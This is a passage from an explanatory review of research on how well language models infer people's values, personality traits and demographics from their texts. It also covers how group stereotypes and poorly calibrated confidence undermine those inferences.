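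Twelve models make 66 pairs, so ten values in 245 conversations would allow 161,700 comparisons, but the analysis contains only 53,389. If the others are missing because at least one model answered "no data", a pair of models could typically both rate only about three of the ten values in a conversation. Ana's portrait covers five subjects, including tradition and power, which her messages never discuss directly.

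Yun and colleagues also showed participants two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from Gemini's answers. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. But some disagreements between the charts came from how participants had answered the questionnaire. One woman who preferred Gemini's chart realised she had misread some questions, and another participant blamed a habit of choosing middle answers.

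A person's approval is weak evidence that an AI has inferred their values accurately. In another part of the study, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well AI-written answers to questions about wealth, community and their personal lives represented them. Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 5, but answers based on random values still averaged about 3.6. Some participants began to doubt their own questionnaire answers after reading Gemini's fluent explanations.

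### From blog posts to value scores

Instead of asking a model for an overall impression, a program can score each statement separately and average the results. Ye and colleagues took this approach with Generative Psychometrics for Values, or GPV, the blog-reading tool whose validity tests the first section described. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo divides a blog into short statements about how the author sees things, such as "Desire to perform well on the next exam."
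2. A small model, trained for the purpose, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value.
3. For a relevant statement, the score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it.
4. The author's score for each value is the average over all the relevant statements.

GPV avoids some of the crude mistakes of word-counting dictionaries. In an example by Ye and colleagues, a child finds some money, gives it to a police officer and mentions a classmate whose goal is to become a pilot. A dictionary counts "money" towards power and "goal" towards self-direction. GPV scores the child's act as benevolence and doesn't attribute the classmate's ambition to the child.

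The second step worked well on 200 questionnaire statements that Ye and colleagues had kept out of the training data. The small model was right about relevance 90% of the time and about direction 91.5% of the time. But 146 of the statements supported the value in question, so always answering "supports" would have been right about direction 73% of the time. Questionnaire statements are also much clearer than most of what people write in blogs.

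Ye and colleagues report that 86.6% of the results for single statements in the blogs were consistent with the blogger's overall score, which they take as evidence of stability. However, the average scores for both men and women were positive on nine of the ten values. If most statements by most bloggers support most values, a statement will usually match a stranger's overall score too. A better test would check whether statements match their own blogger's score more often than a stranger's.

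The match with Schwartz's circle may also be weak evidence about the bloggers' values. Ye and colleagues suggest that GPV gives coherent results for language models because the small model has learned how values relate to one another and uses this. It could do the same with blogs, which would produce a circle even if the scores for individual people were poor.

GPV also measures something slightly different from a person's priorities. Male bloggers scored higher on power (.63) than on universalism (.59), the reverse of the usual order in questionnaires, probably because GPV averages only the statements where a value is relevant. A blogger who mentions promotion favourably twice can score higher on power than on a value he discusses in half the blog, if a few of those mentions are negative.

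### Predicting one opinion from many others

Survey answers are much more explicit than chats or blogs. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduces IndieValueCatalog, a dataset based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and opinions. The researchers converted 253 survey questions into statements such as "I feel very secure these days" and recorded which statements matched the answers of about 93,000 people. Most of the statements express attitudes, so the test is only partly about values in Schwartz's sense.

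Jiang and colleagues gave a model between 50 and 200 of one person's statements and had it choose that person's answers to 39 other questions. They did this for 800 people, using three different sets of hidden questions. The easier version of the test grouped answers by direction, so "very secure" and "quite secure" counted as the same, while the harder version kept finer distinctions.

| Method | Easier version | Harder version |
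|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% | – |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

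On the easier version, the first 50 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about six points, and the next 150 raised it by only three more. Even with all 200, GPT-4o did worse than a program that always chooses the most common answer. The other nine models that Jiang and colleagues tested also did worse than this program, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came very close with 64.7%.

GPT-4o's problem began before it saw any statements. When it knew nothing about the person, it scored ten points below the most common answer, so it was a poor judge of what people in general would say. It lacked normative accuracy as well as distinctive accuracy. Some of the improvement from the statements may therefore have come from learning what kind of society the person lived in. Demographics alone helped almost as much as 50 statements did. (Accuracy also varied between demographic groups.)

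On the harder version, GPT-4o did worse with 200 statements than with demographics alone. Whether someone chooses "very" or "quite" may depend as much on how they use a scale as on what they think, and GPT-4o apparently couldn't infer that habit from the statements.

The 73.7% came from a simple matching method. For each person, it found the other survey respondents who shared the most answers with that person, then chose the most common answer among them. The method used no information about what the questions meant, so the 200 answers must have contained useful information that GPT-4o had not used.

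Training helped a model use more of the information in a person's statements. Given 200 statements, a small version of Llama 3.1 scored 54.3% before training and 74.7% afterwards. But the trained model still corrected only about 28% of the errors made by always choosing the most common answer. Even with 200 explicit answers from a person, every method tried failed to predict much of what that person would say next.

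How much the statements helped also depended on the subject. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religious questions from 37.2% to 72.8%, but left it almost unchanged on economic ones (58.3% to 58.0%). Someone who says they don't believe in life after death gives strong hints about their other religious answers. Economic opinions seem less closely related to one another, or at least GPT-4o couldn't detect the connections.

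These models date from 2024, and researchers have since looked for better ways to present a person's answers. Many call a program that answers on behalf of a particular person a "digital twin". In *ValueSim*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a model write a life story from up to 232 of a person's known answers, then use the story to predict new answers. The predictions were more than 10% more accurate than those of a method that looks up relevant past answers.

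Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise each area of the survey separately, interpreting the answers as a sociologist would. They then hid one area at a time and had the model predict it from the others. Their profiles improved accuracy by 5.3% over plain lists of statements like those of Jiang and colleagues. This improvement doesn't by itself show that a model can do better than always guessing the most common answer, which GPT-4o failed to do.

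Wang and colleagues' abstract gives more prominence to a figure of 90.78%, the model's score for filling in a questionnaire from a profile that already summarised the same answers. The scoring accepted any answer in the right general range. The model wasn't predicting unknown answers, so the figure is more useful as a measure of what a summary loses. The model recovered only 78% of the economic answers, even though they had gone into the profile. An older method that turns answers into a backstory recovered 69% across all subjects.

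### Compressing past ratings into a profile

A chatbot that remembers its users may keep a short description of each one instead of everything they have said. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much predictive information such a description can hold in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They used ratings on questions where people often disagree, such as whether a comment is hateful or whether to support a policy. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of one rater's past ratings and wrote a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain them. A smaller model, trained on data from other raters, then used the profile to predict that rater's remaining ratings.

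Sorensen and colleagues measured the result as usable information. When the smaller model gives probability p to the answer that the rater actually chose, its loss is −log(p), which is small if it expected that answer and large if it didn't. Then

usable information = average loss without the profile − average loss with the profile

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 50% when it knows nothing about the rater, 60% when it has the profile and 65% when it has the past ratings. The losses are then 1.00, 0.74 and 0.62 bits. The profile therefore provides 0.26 bits of usable information and the ratings provide 0.38, so the profile keeps about 70% of the usable information in the ratings.

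On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of what the model could learn from the past ratings. As the example shows, the predictions may still improve only slightly. The figure doesn't mean that a profile captures 70% of a person's values or that 70% of the predictions are correct.

The profiles contained more usable information than demographics in every dataset that allowed a comparison, except a survey of American political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a great deal. Using both together generally worked best. One of the four large datasets consists of moral judgments made from the standpoint of particular values, rights and duties rather than individual people. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, and a value profile of the duty to keep promises is presumably easier to write than one of a person.

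A second analysis suggests that many of the profiles described types of people rather than individuals. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into groups and gave each group a single profile. For political opinions and ratings of toxic language, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as a separate one for each person. Two profiles kept 51% of the usable information for the political opinions and 60% for the toxicity ratings. In the political survey, one group was mostly liberals and another almost entirely conservatives. Sorting people into a few types is useful for prediction, but it falls far short of identifying what matters to a particular person.

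Many of the descriptions also concern attitudes, such as "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade". Sorensen and colleagues didn't compare the profiles with raters' own accounts of their values, and they warn that several values could explain the same ratings. A man might mark few comments as hateful because he values free speech, or because he's used to rough talk at work. A profile that gives the wrong reason can still predict his next rating correctly, but mislead a chatbot that uses it to advise him about something else.

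### Guided conversations and two-hour interviews

Models do better when people answer direct questions about their lives. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people answer 20 open questions from a chatbot, such as how they had handled a recent mistake. The chatbot could ask follow-up questions, and a second model estimated each person's Big Five traits from all the transcripts. Its scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire, ranging from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. The average correlation of .46 is close to the .44 that Peters and colleagues found when their chatbot tried to work out people's personalities.

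Matšenas and colleagues also call the scores for three of the traits statistically equivalent to the questionnaire's because the averages didn't differ significantly. But a model that gave all 33 people the group's average score would pass that test. The correlations are better evidence, though a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the .58 correlation runs from about .3 to .8.

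The best-known test with much more material is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans about their lives and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, so Park and colleagues could allow for the fact that people don't always agree with themselves:

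normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's own consistency

On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the models chose the person's answer about 69% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85%. Matšenas and colleagues describe this result as 85% accuracy, but the models got about 31 answers in 100 wrong, rather than 15.

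Normalising is fair in principle, because no model can reliably predict an answer that changes from one fortnight to the next. For the same reason, the scores of 60% to 75% in the World Values Survey tests are closer to the practical maximum than they look. But normalising also raises the scores of uninformed guesses. If always choosing the most common answer were right 65% of the time in this survey, as it was in the easier version of IndieValueCatalog, its normalised accuracy would be 80%.

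Park and colleagues also tested models that knew only a person's demographics. These reached a normalised accuracy of about 71%, about 14 points lower than models given the interviews. That is a clear gain, but demographics are a weak baseline. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o with demographics alone did worse than always guessing the most common answer. Each interview also had more than a hundred times as many words as Ana's five messages, and the participants had agreed to talk about themselves for two hours.

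## Guessing a person's group, and guessing values from the group

In their interview study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave some models only a participant's demographics, taken from a survey. A chatbot usually has to guess these. Ana hasn't told her chatbot her age or where she lives, but her name suggests she is a woman, "Leeds" suggests she lives in England, and a sister's wedding suggests she is in her twenties or thirties. The model can then fill gaps in its description of her with whatever it associates with Englishwomen of that age.

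Models are often good at guessing a person's group from their texts. Guessing the person's values from that group is much less reliable, even when the group is right, because members of a group differ so much from one another.

### Why facts are easier to infer

A text can contain a clue that points to a single answer about its writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". Hook turns are particular to Melbourne's roads, and GPT-4 correctly placed the user there. In another example, a student mentions doing obligatory "RS", Switzerland's basic military training, before university. Only men have to do it, so the writer is almost certainly a man.

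Very few remarks reveal someone's values this conclusively. Facts are also easier to check than values. A researcher can check a guess about Ana's city against where she lives, but has to check a guess about her values against a questionnaire that has errors of its own.

Staab and colleagues randomly sampled 520 Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 forums likely to reveal something personal. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded up to eight attributes for each person, such as age, sex, location and income. They could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, while the models received only the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The first guess matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2%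 for location, 78.3% for age (usually within five years), 71.6% for occupation and 62.5% for income.

GPT-4's 85% accuracy may not extend to Reddit users in general, because the test used only the labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" about. These made up 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). For the other three-quarters, the researchers presumably found no good clue. The labels were also their own inferences, so if they and GPT-4 both mistook a woman who writes about engines for a man, the test would count GPT-4's answer as correct. A separate test with independent labels is more reassuring. Given 100 tweets from each of 1,900 Twitter users, half of them women, GPT-4 identified the writer's gender 90.2% of the time. The best specialised program in an earlier competition scored 82.2% on similar data.

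Removing the obvious clues from a text only partly prevents correct guesses. After Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete places, names, dates and numbers from the Reddit comments, GPT-4 still got 55% of the locations right.

### Demographics from ChatGPT logs

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their own demographics. The researchers removed every message in which a language model found an explicit statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the categories and weighted by category size, where 1 is perfect.

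| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Program using simple text features | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | .26 | .52 | .86 |
| Gender | .52 | .64 | .76 |
| Age (four brackets) | .23 | .48 | .51 |

Country was the easiest to guess, partly because Brazilians tend to write in Portuguese. Age was hard to guess. Llama hardly beat the simple program, and its score was far lower than GPT-4's 78% on Reddit might suggest. A likely reason for the gap is that Staab and colleagues tested age only where a careful reader could find a clue to it.

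For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also asked about religion, education, income and voting. From the ChatGPT logs, the model scored .78 for education and .71 for religion, but only .56 for income and .52 for voting preference. It scored .88 for gender in this group, but always answering "male" would have scored .74, because 174 of the 212 were men.

More specific guesses are also harder. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave models 50 tweets per user and asked for the user's occupation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek performed similarly on broad job categories, and both did worse on narrow ones. Getting several traits right together is harder than getting any one of them right. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models saw only the names on 263 profiles from X. They got gender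 right 94% of the time, race or ethnicity 69% and age group 35%, but all three together 23% of the time.

### Politics among people who rarely discuss it

A person's political side is somewhere between a fact and an attitude. Early programs seemed to detect it very well. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) suspected that the programs did well because researchers had tested them mostly on politicians and open partisans. They trained and tested the same kind of program on three sets of Americans, using up to 1,000 recent tweets from each person.

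| Twitter users | Always the more common party | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 397 politicians | 51% | 91% |
| 1,837 people who stated their politics in their profile | 53% | 84% |
| 262 people who discussed politics without such a label | 60% | 68% |

With a thousand tweets per person, the program was only eight percentage points better at identifying the party of people in the last group than a rule that called everyone a Democrat. Even these people were unusually easy to label, because Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 ordinary users and kept only the roughly 3% who had tweeted about politics and whose party at least three out of five paid readers could agree on.

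Language models can infer political leanings from texts that aren't about politics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o whether a writer was a Republican or a Democrat. Using only the non-political texts it was most confident about, the model scored .685 for users of Debate.org, a debating site, and .799 for Reddit users. Random guessing would score .5. The model did especially well on Debate.org posts about religion (.742) and less well on posts about sports, music and fashion. It also treated some cultural references, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla, as political signals. Accuracy remained well above chance when the researchers used a stricter filter to remove political content.

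However, the Reddit users came from two partisan forums, where fellow supporters had consistently upvoted their comments. The Debate.org users had stated a party and enjoyed arguing in public. Everyone in the test was on one side or the other, so the model never had to recognise someone who had no party or didn't care about politics. The figures therefore probably overstate how well GPT-4o would do with people like Ana. The older programs also did worse on people who were less political than those researchers usually tested.

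### Age, and a system that acts on it

Age is hard to guess partly because a text's style reflects its audience as well as its author. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten answers to the extra-credit question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from a college biology course. A 17-year-old boy wrote formally that happiness has numerous interpretations. A 28-year-old woman mentioned a roof over her head and a full belly, and a 45-year-old man joked about season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match the answers to their writers.

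Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored 35%, 25% and 23%, compared with 33% for random matching. DeepSeek assigned the boy's answer to an adult 90% of the time. When the models had to estimate his age without a list of options, even the best was right only a third of the time, although Lee accepted any estimate within three years or any range that included 17. Lee chose these answers because they run against the stereotype, so the results don't measure how often such mistakes happen. But the weaker models erred in a consistent direction, taking formal writing as a sign of an adult.

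ChatGPT already acts on guesses about users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when its owner is active and what age the owner gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics that people discuss as a signal. If the system decides that a user may be a minor, or isn't confident either way, it limits content such as gore and romantic role-play.

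OpenAI gives no error rate in either description, but The Decoder and Sherwood News cite a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. If ChatGPT has about 100 million underage users a week, as The Decoder states, 12% would be about 12 million people.

Age detection also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who got stuck in the teen version. Even a low rate of this error could affect many people, because adults outnumber minors. Suppose one user in ten is a minor, and the system flags 88% of minors and 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people it restricted would be adults.

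Adults whom the system misjudges can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, but Ana has no document to prove that she cares about security if a model wrongly infers that she doesn't.

### Filling gaps with the group average

Suppose a model knows Ana's group correctly and also gets a rough reading of her score on some value from her messages. If scores within the group and errors in the readings both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of her score is a weighted average:

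estimate = w × reading from her messages + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of true scores within the group divided by the variance of the readings, which contain both true differences and errors. This equals r², where r is the correlation between the readings and the true scores. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of people's traits correlated with self-reports at about .12 after 15 requests to an ordinary assistant. If a reading of someone's values were equally good, w would be about .014, and the best estimate would give the group average almost 99% of the weight. The correlation reached .44 when a chatbot deliberately probed people's personalities, but even then the group average would get about 81% of the weight.

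For example, suppose the women in Ana's group average +0.6 on self-direction of action, and the estimate from her five messages alone is +1.4. The messages raise the best estimate from the group average to only +0.61 if r is .12, or +0.75 if r is .44.

Relying on the group average is sensible when there's so little evidence, but a portrait doesn't show where its claims came from. "Ana values her independence" sounds like something the model learned from her messages, even though nearly all the support for it may come from what other women are like. A language model also doesn't explicitly calculate how much weight to give the group average, so it may keep using an assumption about the group even when her messages contradict it.

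Even a real difference between groups is a poor guide to individuals. Take two equally large groups whose average scores on tradition differ by half a standard deviation, with the same spread in each. A model that puts everyone from the more traditional group in the upper half of the population, and everyone else in the lower half, will be right about this share of people:

P(correct half) = Φ(d/2)

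Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. For d = 0.5 the result is .60, so the model misjudges 40 people in every 100. It would misjudge about 46 if d were 0.2, and about 31 even if d were 1.

Those figures assume that the model knows which group each person belongs to. In Zaman and Garimella's test, Llama identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. If men and women differed by half a standard deviation on some value, a model that guessed their gender this well and then guessed the value from it would put about 58 men in 100 in the correct half. For women it would do no better than a coin flip. (This assumes that the women it mistakes for men have the same values as other women. If they are closer to the male average, the mistakes do less damage.)

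### Stereotypes in models and in people

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations and found four common assumptions: technical topics suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and contemporary interests suggest someone young. Llama's errors fit these assumptions. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It failed to identify about a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis. In one run, it named a country outside the four in the study 124 times, and 113 of those answers were the United States or Britain.

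Some mistakes about nationality didn't come from a Western default, though. Llama's precision for India was .88, which implies that it labeled about 60 people from the other countries as Indian. Many of them may have been Pakistani.

Defaults can also make inference look faster than it is. Zaman and Garimella report that, when the model got a user's gender right, it typically settled on the answer from the first 5% of the user's history. But a model that assumed everyone was male until it saw evidence otherwise would be right about every man immediately, without learning anything about him. The model in the study needed, on average, 21% of the history to settle on the right answer for men and 37% for women.

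People make similar mistakes. *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"* (Carpenter, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2017) had people guess the gender, age, education and politics of social media users from their posts, then looked for the words that misled them. The raters were often right, but they gave too much weight to words that fit a stereotype. Even if women write "cute" more often than men, some men write it too. Language models learn from human writing, so they have probably picked up some of the same exaggerations.

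A model can make such assumptions without anyone asking it to describe the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) calls this implicit personalization and tests how it develops over a conversation. The researchers wrote artificial conversations that contained stereotypical hints about a user. They asked the models about the user and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect information in a model's internal activity. The models inferred demographics from the hints. For some groups, the assumption persisted even after the user stated a different identity. The researchers could largely correct it by adjusting the model's internal activity.

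These assumptions affect the answers people get. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations both to users who stated their identity and to users who only hinted at it. The chatbots didn't make clear that the user's identity had influenced the recommendations, so asking a model whether it has stereotyped someone is a poor check.

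Dialect can have the same effect. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standardized American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked what the speakers were like. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about Black people openly, the models' descriptions were much more favourable, so a test that only asks a model for its opinion of a group would have missed the problem.

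### Cues that mean different things

A model may also misread people because the same words don't carry the same information in every group. In its simplest form, a prediction from one cue is

predicted score = a + b × frequency of the cue

If a group uses a word more often for reasons unrelated to the trait, researchers can correct the predictions by changing the intercept, a, for that group. If the word is less informative in that group, the slope, b, is wrong as well, and adding or subtracting a constant won't correct the predictions.

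*Key Language Markers of Depression on Social Media Depend on Race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of 868 Black and White Americans, matched for age and gender. White users who wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often tended to report more depression on a questionnaire, a well-known pattern that didn't hold for Black users. Programs that predicted depression from language also worked poorly for Black users, even when trained only on Black users' posts. Collecting more text from a neglected group may therefore not be enough if the questionnaire, or the kind of writing, captures less about that group.

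Cues to values could differ in the same way. Where "God willing" is an everyday phrase, it reveals little about how much a speaker values tradition. "Kindly do the needful" is a stock phrase in Indian offices, but a model trained mostly on American email could mistake it for deference. People who write in a second language may also sound stiffer than they are because they learned it from textbooks. In Lee's experiment, some models readily drew conclusions about a person from formal writing.

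Jiang and colleagues measure how unequal a model's accuracy is with the Value Inequity Index, which is based on the standard deviation of accuracy across demographic groups. A lower score means more equal accuracy. If a model's accuracy is 70%, 66%, 62% and 58% for four groups, the standard deviation is about 4.5 points. A model with 55% accuracy for every group would have a standard deviation of zero, although it would be less accurate for all four. The index also can't distinguish bias from differences in how predictable people are. If nearly everyone in one country gives the same answers about religion, a model will do better there even if it treats every country alike.

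Some errors shift nearly everyone's ratings in the same direction. In *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, the study of 155 Czech letter-writers mentioned earlier, Derner, Kučera and colleagues found that ChatGPT had a positivity bias, rating people too favourably on all five personality traits. A model with this bias can rank people reasonably well and still describe nearly all of them too favourably. In the chatbot experiment by Peters and colleagues, however, GPT-4's ratings were too low. Anyone who uses such ratings should check for a shift in their own model and language rather than assume one from another study.

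### When group information improves accuracy

Group information can still make guesses more accurate on average, as tests by Jiang and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues showed. It is most useful when the question is closely tied to the group, as political opinions are to party, or when the model has little other information about the person.

In both of those studies, people had stated their demographics themselves. A model that has to guess them benefits much less. Suppose two equally large groups have averages that are s above and s below the overall average. Using the overall average for everyone adds s² to a model's average squared error, compared with knowing each person's group. Guessing the group and using its average adds nothing when the guess is right and (2s)², or 4s², when it is wrong. If a share q of the guesses are wrong, the added error is 4qs², which is less than s²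 only if q is below 25%. A model that treats its guesses as certain must therefore identify the group correctly more than 75% of the time to do better than ignoring groups. Llama got gender right for about 76% of the people in Zaman and Garimella's study, just above that threshold. A model that allowed for its uncertainty would move its estimate only part of the way towards the group average.

The model also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how large the difference is. If the group's true distance from the overall average is s but the model uses k times that distance, the added error is (k − 1)²s². Ignoring the group adds an error of s², so using it helps only when k is between 0 and 2. A stereotype that has the right direction still makes predictions worse if it more than doubles the size of the difference.

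Even when a model identifies a person's group correctly, using the group average improves the estimate for some members and worsens it for others. If two groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart, replacing the overall average with the correct group average brings the estimate closer to the truth for about 55% of people and moves it further away for the other 45%. The estimate gets worse for the people least like the rest of their group, and five messages from Ana give little evidence of whether she is one of them.

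## Whether models know when they are guessing

A model with little evidence about Ana could still be useful if it made clear how little it had. It could mark one claim as close to a coin flip and another as fairly safe, and a chatbot could then act only on the safe one. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

That match is called calibration. About 70% of the predictions a calibrated model makes with 70% confidence should be correct, according to the definition in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026). Researchers check this by grouping judgments by stated confidence and calculating each group's hit rate. The table shows an invented model that made 1,000 claims such as "this user cares more about tradition than the average person does".

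| Stated confidence | Claims | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 58% |
| 75% | 300 | 63% |
| 90% | 500 | 65% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which weights the gap in each group by the group's size:

calibration error = Σ (share of claims in the group × |stated confidence − hit rate|)

For the invented model this is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 25, or 16.5 percentage points. The model could reduce its error to zero by stating 63% confidence every time, because 63% of its claims are correct overall. But then its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which claims to trust. A good test therefore also checks whether a model is right more often when it is more confident.

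Real models tend to be too confident as well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study across a range of tasks, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, although reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates.

### What honest confidence looks like

Suppose the scores that a program gives to people's texts correlate at .30 with how much they value tradition, and one user's text score is one standard deviation above average. If both kinds of score follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the user's true score is much closer to the average:

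best estimate = r × text score = .30 × 1 = .30 standard deviations above average

The true scores of people with this text score still vary a lot. Their standard deviation is √(1 − r²), or about .95 of the standard deviation in the whole population. The chance that the user is above average at all is therefore

P(above average) = Φ(r × text score / √(1 − r²)) = Φ(.30/.95) = .62

The user's text score is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people's, but it justifies only 62% confidence that they care more about tradition than average. A score two standard deviations above average would justify 74% confidence. Being 90% sure which side of the average someone is on would require a score about four standard deviations from it, which only about one person in 22,000 has. If the correlation were .12, as in GPT-4's trait ratings from ordinary assistant requests, a score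 one standard deviation above average would justify only 55% confidence.

A statement such as "you value tradition" leaves out both this uncertainty and the comparison with other people. Someone who values tradition slightly more than average probably still ranks it below most other values, as most people do. A more accurate version would be "you may care slightly more about tradition than most people, but there's nearly a 40% chance that this is wrong".

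### When confidence doesn't follow accuracy

In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Marco Piastra and Patrizia Catellani (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could judge its own readings of people. They used 2,347 essays, in which psychology students wrote down whatever was on their minds for 20 minutes, and tweets from 294 people, most of whom supplied exactly 100. All the writers had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The researchers asked GPT-4o to score each trait from −0.5 to +0.5 and to rate its confidence in each score from 0 to 1. They ran every request four times and averaged the results.

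| Trait | Essays: confidence | Essays: correlation with self-report | Tweets: confidence | Tweets: correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .73 | .27 | .80 | .10 |
| Neuroticism | .82 | .29 | .70 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .66 | .24 | .66 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .68 | .28 | .66 | .22 |
| Openness | .71 | .25 | .79 | -.03 |

GPT-4o's confidence should at least be higher where its scores are better, although a confidence of .80 doesn't strictly mean an 80% chance of being right, because the prompt didn't define a correct score. With the tweets, GPT-4o was most confident about extraversion and openness, the two traits with the lowest correlations. With the essays, it was most confident about neuroticism, which had the highest correlation but also the largest average error of the five traits. GPT-4o rated the students as far more neurotic than they rated themselves.

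Piastra and Catellani then gradually raised the minimum confidence a score needed to be included. The remaining scores were higher on average but tended to be less accurate. GPT-4o was apparently more confident when a trait seemed strongly present in the text, but that isn't necessarily good evidence about the writer. A student who spends 20 minutes worrying about an exam may seem very neurotic only because the exam is the next day.

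GPT-4o's confidence scores stayed fairly high as the researchers removed tweets and the correlations fell towards zero, for example with conscientiousness and openness. An app that displayed these scores could therefore make its judgements about someone look fairly certain after only a few messages.

Models that recommend products show a similar pattern. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), average stated confidence was between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, and it depended more on the model than on the product catalogue. A model whose confidence hardly changes will be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. It will also look well calibrated on any task where its accuracy happens to match its usual confidence.

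Asking a chatbot whether it is sure about a portrait it has just written may not help much either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in their own answers than in users' answers. Their confidence in one group of wrong answers was close to zero when the user had given them and as high as 60% when the model had.

### When stated uncertainty helps

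The results were better in Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* The researchers gave models details about a real person, such as education, location and religion, and asked which of two options that person had chosen. The choices came from American opinion surveys and from PRISM, a dataset in which people chose between chatbot replies. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted 80 or more as high.

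| Model and data | Share of cases with high certainty | Hit rate, high certainty | Hit rate, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, opinions | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4, chatbot replies | 12% | about 90% | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B, opinions | 45% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, opinions | 97% | 57% | 58% |

GPT-4's certainty helped indicate whether its answers were right, while GPT-3.5 was highly certain almost every time and did little better than a coin flip. GPT-4 also became less certain when it had less information. Given only a person's religion, it was highly certain on 10 of the 3,015 opinion questions, compared with 480 when it had more information.

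GPT-4 didn't become much less certain about the chatbot replies, however. Given only a person's religion, it was still highly certain in 92 cases (down from 120) and right in 88% of them. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two replies was often clearly better, whoever was choosing. Much of GPT-4's success on that dataset therefore came from predicting what people in general prefer (normative accuracy).

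Dong and colleagues also asked people to make the same judgments on 300 of the opinion questions. A majority vote of three people was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. When highly certain, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time and people 71%, but each had fewer than 50 such cases, so the difference could easily be luck.

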